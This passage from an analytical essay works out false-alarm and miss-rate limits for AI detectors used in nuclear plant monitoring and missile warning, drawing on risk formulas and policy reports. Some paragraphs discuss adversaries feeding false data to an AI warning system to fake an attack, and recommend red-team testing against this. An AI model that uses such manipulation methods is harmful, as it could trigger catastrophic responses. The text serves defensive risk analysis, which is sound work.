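If 1% of failures are shared, the fourth safeguard makes almost no difference. A state would do better to look for the shared cause, which might be a back-up model trained on the same simulated attacks as the main one, or a crisis in which everyone already expects an attack.

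Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, think American policy creates a shared cause of error. The president can "launch under attack", firing missiles before the enemy's arrive. This option leaves officers and leaders only minutes to act and pressures them all to trust the first warning.

The assumption of one false report a year may also be too low. American officers dealt with about 98 possible threats a year in 1979 and 1980. At that rate, three independent safeguards would give a yearly accident probability of about one in 10,000.

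### From tolerable harm to a false-alarm rate

An engineer who has to specify a detector needs to run this calculation backwards. Let *N* be the number of decisions the detector makes in a year, *p* its false-alarm rate per decision, and *C* the chance that a false alarm leads to harm. Nearly all inputs are harmless, so false alarms will cause about *N* × *p* × *C* harmful events a year. If the tolerable number is *H*, then

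*p* ≤ *H* / (*N* × *C*)

A plant monitor that decides every 30 seconds makes 1.05 million decisions a year. Suppose the harm is a needless reactor shutdown, that the owner will tolerate one in ten years (*H* = 0.1), and that operators shut down the reactor after one false alarm in 1,000 (*C* = 0.001). Then

*p* ≤ 0.1 / (1,050,000 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000095, or about 0.01%

This is ten times stricter than Argonne's alarm budget. The next table applies the formula to other uses. All the inputs are illustrative, and the missile-warning system is assumed to make one decision a second.

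| Use | Decisions a year (*N*) | Tolerable harm a year (*H*) | Chance that a false alarm causes it (*C*) | Highest false-alarm rate (*p*) | False alarms allowed (*H*/*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance adviser | 18,250 | 5 needless repairs | 1 in 10 | 0.27% | 50 a year |
| Plant monitor | 1.05 million | 0.1 needless shutdowns | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 100 a year |
| Missile warning, three independent safeguards | 31.5 million | 1 in 10 million launches | 1 in a million | 1 in 315 million | 1 in 10 years |
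| Missile warning, 1% of safeguard failures shared | 31.5 million | 1 in 10 million launches | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 32 billion | 1 in 1,000 years |

The last column does not depend on how often the detector decides, so it is a good place to start when comparing designs. It also gives a rough test length. By the Sizewell B formula, testers need to run the detector for about three times the allowed interval without a false alarm to be 95% confident that it meets the requirement. For the plant monitor, that is 11 days of harmless operation, or about 31,500 decisions, though successive readings are so similar that a real test would have to be much longer. For missile warning, it is 30 years, or about 3,000 years if the safeguards share 1% of their failures.

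Missed events need a limit of their own. Let *m* be the share of real events that the detector misses, *E* the number of real events a year, *K* the chance that a miss leads to harm, and *M* the tolerable number of harmful misses a year. Then

*m* ≤ *M* / (*E* × *K*)

If a plant develops two serious faults a year, one missed fault in 100 causes major damage, and the owner will tolerate such damage once in 1,000 years, then the miss rate *m* can be at most 0.001 / (2 × 0.01) = 5%. The monitor therefore has to catch at least 95% of faults, which testers could show by staging about 60 faults if the monitor misses none of them.

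The limit is much harder to meet if the AI is the protection system. Suppose a reactor needs to trip once a year and every failure to trip damages the core. To stay within the American figure of one case of core damage in 10,000 years, the AI could fail at most once in 10,000 demands. That is the best reliability ONR accepts for any single computer-based system, and it leaves no allowance for core damage from other causes.

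### The case for stricter limits

General frameworks leave these numbers to the organisation, so any fixed nuclear limit would be stricter than what they supply. The first reason to make such a limit demanding is that the harm can't be undone. Nobody can call back a missile the way a bank can refund a customer whose card its software wrongly blocked. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving one accident with many early deaths more weight than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents. A regulator who agreed would choose a lower *H* for catastrophes than one who counted only expected deaths.

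A count of deaths also leaves out other losses. The American safety goals cover only health, although the NRC's staff acknowledged after Chernobyl that contaminated land can be a major harm to society. They decided against a numerical goal for land contamination, partly because their methods for predicting it were too weak.

Engineers in most industries can also correct an optimistic estimate after the first few accidents. Nuclear forces have no such accidents to learn from, and a state that waited for one to reveal a bad warning system would discover the fault through a catastrophe. Rowan points out in *A Perfect Record* that no nuclear weapon has ever been launched or detonated by accident, despite several close calls. That record is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about very small probabilities. By the Sizewell B formula, 80 years without an accidental launch show with 95% confidence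 only that the rate is below about one every 27 years, which is some 370,000 times the proposed cap.

The rarity of attacks also encourages automation bias. Falcone and colleagues note that a model watching for missiles will correctly report "no attack" nearly all the time, which makes it look more accurate than it is. This bias raises *C* even if the software doesn't change.

Adversaries are a further reason for strictness, and the formula as it stands leaves them out. It treats false alarms as accidents that happen at a steady rate, whereas an attacker can try to cause one at the worst moment. Falcone and colleagues expect a major nuclear power to use false data mainly to hide its missiles, and a terrorist group or smaller country to fake an attack in the hope of starting a war between others. If there are *A* attempts a year, a share *s* of them produce a false alarm, and the safeguards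 then fail with probability *D*, the total expected harm is

*N* × *p* × *C* + *A* × *s* × *D*

If an attacker targets the detector once a year with a 1% chance of success, and the other safeguards fail once in 10,000 times under attack, the attempts add one in a million to the annual probability of a launch. That is ten times the launch cap, even if the detector never raises a false alarm on ordinary inputs. A low false-alarm rate therefore cannot by itself justify relying on a warning system. States also need to limit the share of attacks that succeed and have a red team test whether the system stays within that limit.

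### Can anyone know the inputs?

One objection to these calculations is that they multiply guesses. In the event tree, each of the three safeguards failed once in 100 times. If the true rate for each is between one in ten and one in 1,000, the yearly probability of an accidental launch is between one in 1,000 and one in a billion. The cap lies inside that range, so a government could not use the calculation to determine whether its system was acceptable.

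Reactor regulators had the same difficulty, even though they had better data. In 1980 the NRC's advisers doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that large-scale fuel melting would happen much less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and other multiple failures. In 1990 the commissioners said that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. They also recognised that how well a plant is run is a major source of uncertainty and cannot be quantified in the same way. Saltini and Pan accept that their method has the same weakness with human and organisational failures, which matter most in a false alarm.

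The commissioners still used numbers to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, and kept defence in depth as a separate requirement for each plant. Their advisers had argued that risk estimates would help regulators make more balanced and consistent decisions, provided that they left a margin for error. A proposed rule described in NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026) would give numbers a larger role by letting operators use calculated risks to show that a change to a plant makes accidents at most minimally more frequent. The agency has asked for advice on whether this would work at plants with digital systems, so the question is open even for conventional software.

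For a plant monitor, much of the uncertainty is manageable. The owner knows *N* exactly, can measure *p* on the plant's own data, and can use a simulator to study how operators respond to false alarms. If *C* turned out to be between one in 500 and one in 5,000, the owner could use the worse figure and require a false-alarm rate of about 0.005%. That requirement would be strict but achievable, at least in principle.

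Missile warning has no comparable way around this problem. Using the worst plausible figure for each safeguard would rule out nearly any system, and using the most likely figure would hide the uncertainty. An event tree can still show that a shared cause of failure matters more than a fourth safeguard, since that is true over a wide range of inputs, but it cannot certify that the yearly risk is one in ten million.

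*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes one way to reduce testing for conventional software. If assessors are 95% confident from examining the design that a program has no dangerous faults, then *n* hours of failure-free testing can justify confidence in about another 10*n* hours of operation. A maker of aircraft software could test for 10,000 hours to support the first 100,000 hours of service, then use that service record to support the next, longer period. But the assessors' initial confidence requires an almost complete understanding of the system, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. Like Adelard, they would base the safety claim on simpler guards instead.

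### Numbers that breed false confidence

A precise figure may do harm if the leaders who use it don't understand its limits, even if the people who calculated it did. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) makes this criticism of existing reliability figures for American nuclear command. Hayes directs the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation that obtained the 2020 instruction in which US Strategic Command explains how to test nuclear weapon systems.

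The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the chance that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry it out in time. It also rates one of the radio links to missile sites green at 99% connectivity and red below 96%. However, planners do not include the crews' figure when they estimate whether a weapon will reach its target. Hayes gives the example of a missile that works 90% of the time and a crew that receives and acts on the order 85% of the time. The combined figure is 76.5%, but a planner who looked only at the weapon would see 90%. Each service chooses its own method for estimating the crews' figure, so the results may not be comparable.

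Hayes draws on Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, who argued in 1987 that no single probability could describe how well nuclear communications would work under attack. Links would fail and recover from minute to minute, and any estimate would need so many assumptions that its margin of error would make it useless. Peacetime tests would be a poor guide because people would improvise and equipment would behave differently in a war. Hayes fears that the official figures create an illusion of control, and that a president who believes them may be more willing to use nuclear weapons.

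His evidence concerns whether an order would get through, not whether a false warning would cause one, so the criticism only partly applies here. Most false alarms happen in peacetime, so peacetime records are reasonable evidence about *p*. They are much weaker evidence about *C*, because officers who calmly reject an odd signal on a quiet night may not reject the same signal in a crisis. Averaging the two would be misleading. A report on a warning system should therefore give separate figures for peacetime and for simulated crises, with ranges, and distinguish measured inputs from those based on judgement.

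Hayes wants Strategic Command to extend its tests to AI, measuring false-alarm and detection rates, resistance to manipulated inputs, and failures that affect several kinds of nuclear weapon at once. The danger he describes is greatest when officials combine many uncertain measurements into one percentage and then forget how they got it. A cap on accidental launches encourages this mistake, because checking the cap requires a single number.

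### Fewer false alarms, more misses

A strict false-alarm limit can also make a detector miss more faults. Suppose a plant monitor scores each input, and the scores for harmless inputs and real faults are both normally distributed with the same spread, but faults score five standard deviations higher on average. To meet the false-alarm limit of about 0.01%, the owner must set the alarm threshold 3.73 standard deviations above the harmless average. The monitor then misses about 10% of faults, twice the 5% limit. If the owner lowers the threshold until the monitor misses only 5%, the false-alarm rate rises to about 0.04%, or roughly 420 false alarms a year instead of 100.

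No alarm setting meets both limits, so this monitor is not good enough for the job as specified. A regulator who had set only a false-alarm limit would have accepted it. The owner could look for a better monitor or change the job. For example, if operators had to confirm every alarm on a second instrument before shutting down the reactor, *C* might fall to one in 5,000, and 500 false alarms a year would be tolerable.

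In missile warning, false alarms and missed attacks can both be catastrophic, but a cap on accidental launches covers only false alarms. A government could meet the cap by making its warning system so cautious that it missed real attacks, which might tempt an enemy to strike first. Any agreement that contained a cap would have to let each state set its own limit on misses, and a state that feared a surprise attack might then quietly set its system to raise alarms more readily.

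### When the old system is worse

A fixed limit can also rule out an improvement. If a plant's existing alarms lead to one needless shutdown every two years, an AI monitor that led to one every five years would cut needless shutdowns by more than half, but it would still miss the target of one every ten years.

American reactor regulation has a sensible precedent. In the 1990s the NRC's staff proposed a guideline of one large early release (a serious release before people nearby have time to evacuate) in 100,000 reactor-years. Plants already above the guideline did not have to meet it at once, but the staff expected them to propose only changes that reduced the risk or left it the same. The same rule would suit AI that replaces older equipment, and it fits Saltini and Pan's broader goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war.

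Such a rule needs good evidence about both systems. The new monitor's faults are mostly unknown, so a comparison of average results will tend to make the AI look better than it is. The public may also demand more than a small improvement. Bloomfield and Rushby report a widely held view that self-driving cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. They quote the then head of Volkswagen as saying that even a tenfold cut in Germany's 3,200 yearly road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused the remaining 320. A regulator could reasonably accept a modest improvement in a maintenance tool and still demand a large one before letting AI take over reactor protection.

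### Uses that need no special limit

Many nuclear uses of AI do not justify this effort, and we can use the formulas to identify them. Suppose the plant in the earlier example has a conventional protection system that stops all but one in 10,000 missed faults from causing major damage. The limit on misses becomes 0.001 / (2 × 0.0001) = 5, or 500%. No monitor can miss more than 100% of faults, so the plant would stay within its tolerable accident rate even if the monitor missed every fault. The owner can therefore judge the monitor on cost and convenience, like any other software.

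A stricter limit should therefore depend on how much harm a program's errors could cause, not on whether its use is nuclear. A program that schedules staff training at a nuclear power station needs only a general framework, but one outside the industry may need much more if its errors could kill thousands. Saltini and Pan make a similar distinction within nuclear command between low-stakes tasks, such as making communications more efficient, and high-stakes ones, such as recommending a strike.

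Owners have to check from time to time that the consequences are still low. The monitor may now need a limit if managers have cut inspections since it arrived.

### Uses that no test could justify

For a few uses, the required test is so long that a limit amounts to a ban. If an AI could launch missiles by itself, no safeguard would come after it and *C* would be 1. To show that it met a cap of one in ten million, testers would need about 30 million years of operation without a false alarm. Simulations could provide the running time, but testers couldn't be sure that they resembled a real crisis.

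This is the best argument for prohibiting such uses outright. Even without knowing the true risk, a government can see that nobody could show it to be acceptable. Neither a developer nor a critic can prove whether a system meets the cap, so the argument works only if the burden of proof is on the developer.

Saltini and Pan do not call for a ban. They think that excluding certain kinds of AI could create a false sense of security, because a technology that was not excluded may cause the accident. They concede that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or even the lowest achievable probability unacceptable to humanity. In either case, their method would lead to the same result as a ban, at least for the most dangerous uses.

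The scope of a ban is hard to decide. Nuclear-armed states could easily agree to forbid automatic launch, which none of them is known to want. But that ban would still allow an AI that only advises, even if officers had two minutes to check its advice and nearly always followed it. In that case, *C* would be close to 1 again. A better rule could forbid any arrangement in which an AI warning can lead to a launch without confirmation from sensors and people that do not depend on the same AI. Other countries could not easily verify compliance with this rule, but they could not verify compliance with a numerical cap either.

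States could also reduce the danger without changing the AI by giving leaders more time. Falcone and colleagues favour a policy called "decide under attack", first proposed by a retired American admiral, James Winnefeld. After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike, which forces would carry out even if he were killed or cut off, and cancel it if the warning proved false. They cite simulations in which hundreds of American missiles in silos survive a first strike, so the United States could wait and still be able to respond. In the formula, the delay lowers *C*, which permits more false alarms. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could fake a convincing attack on several systems at once, provoke the delayed order, and then disrupt communications so that the president could not cancel it.
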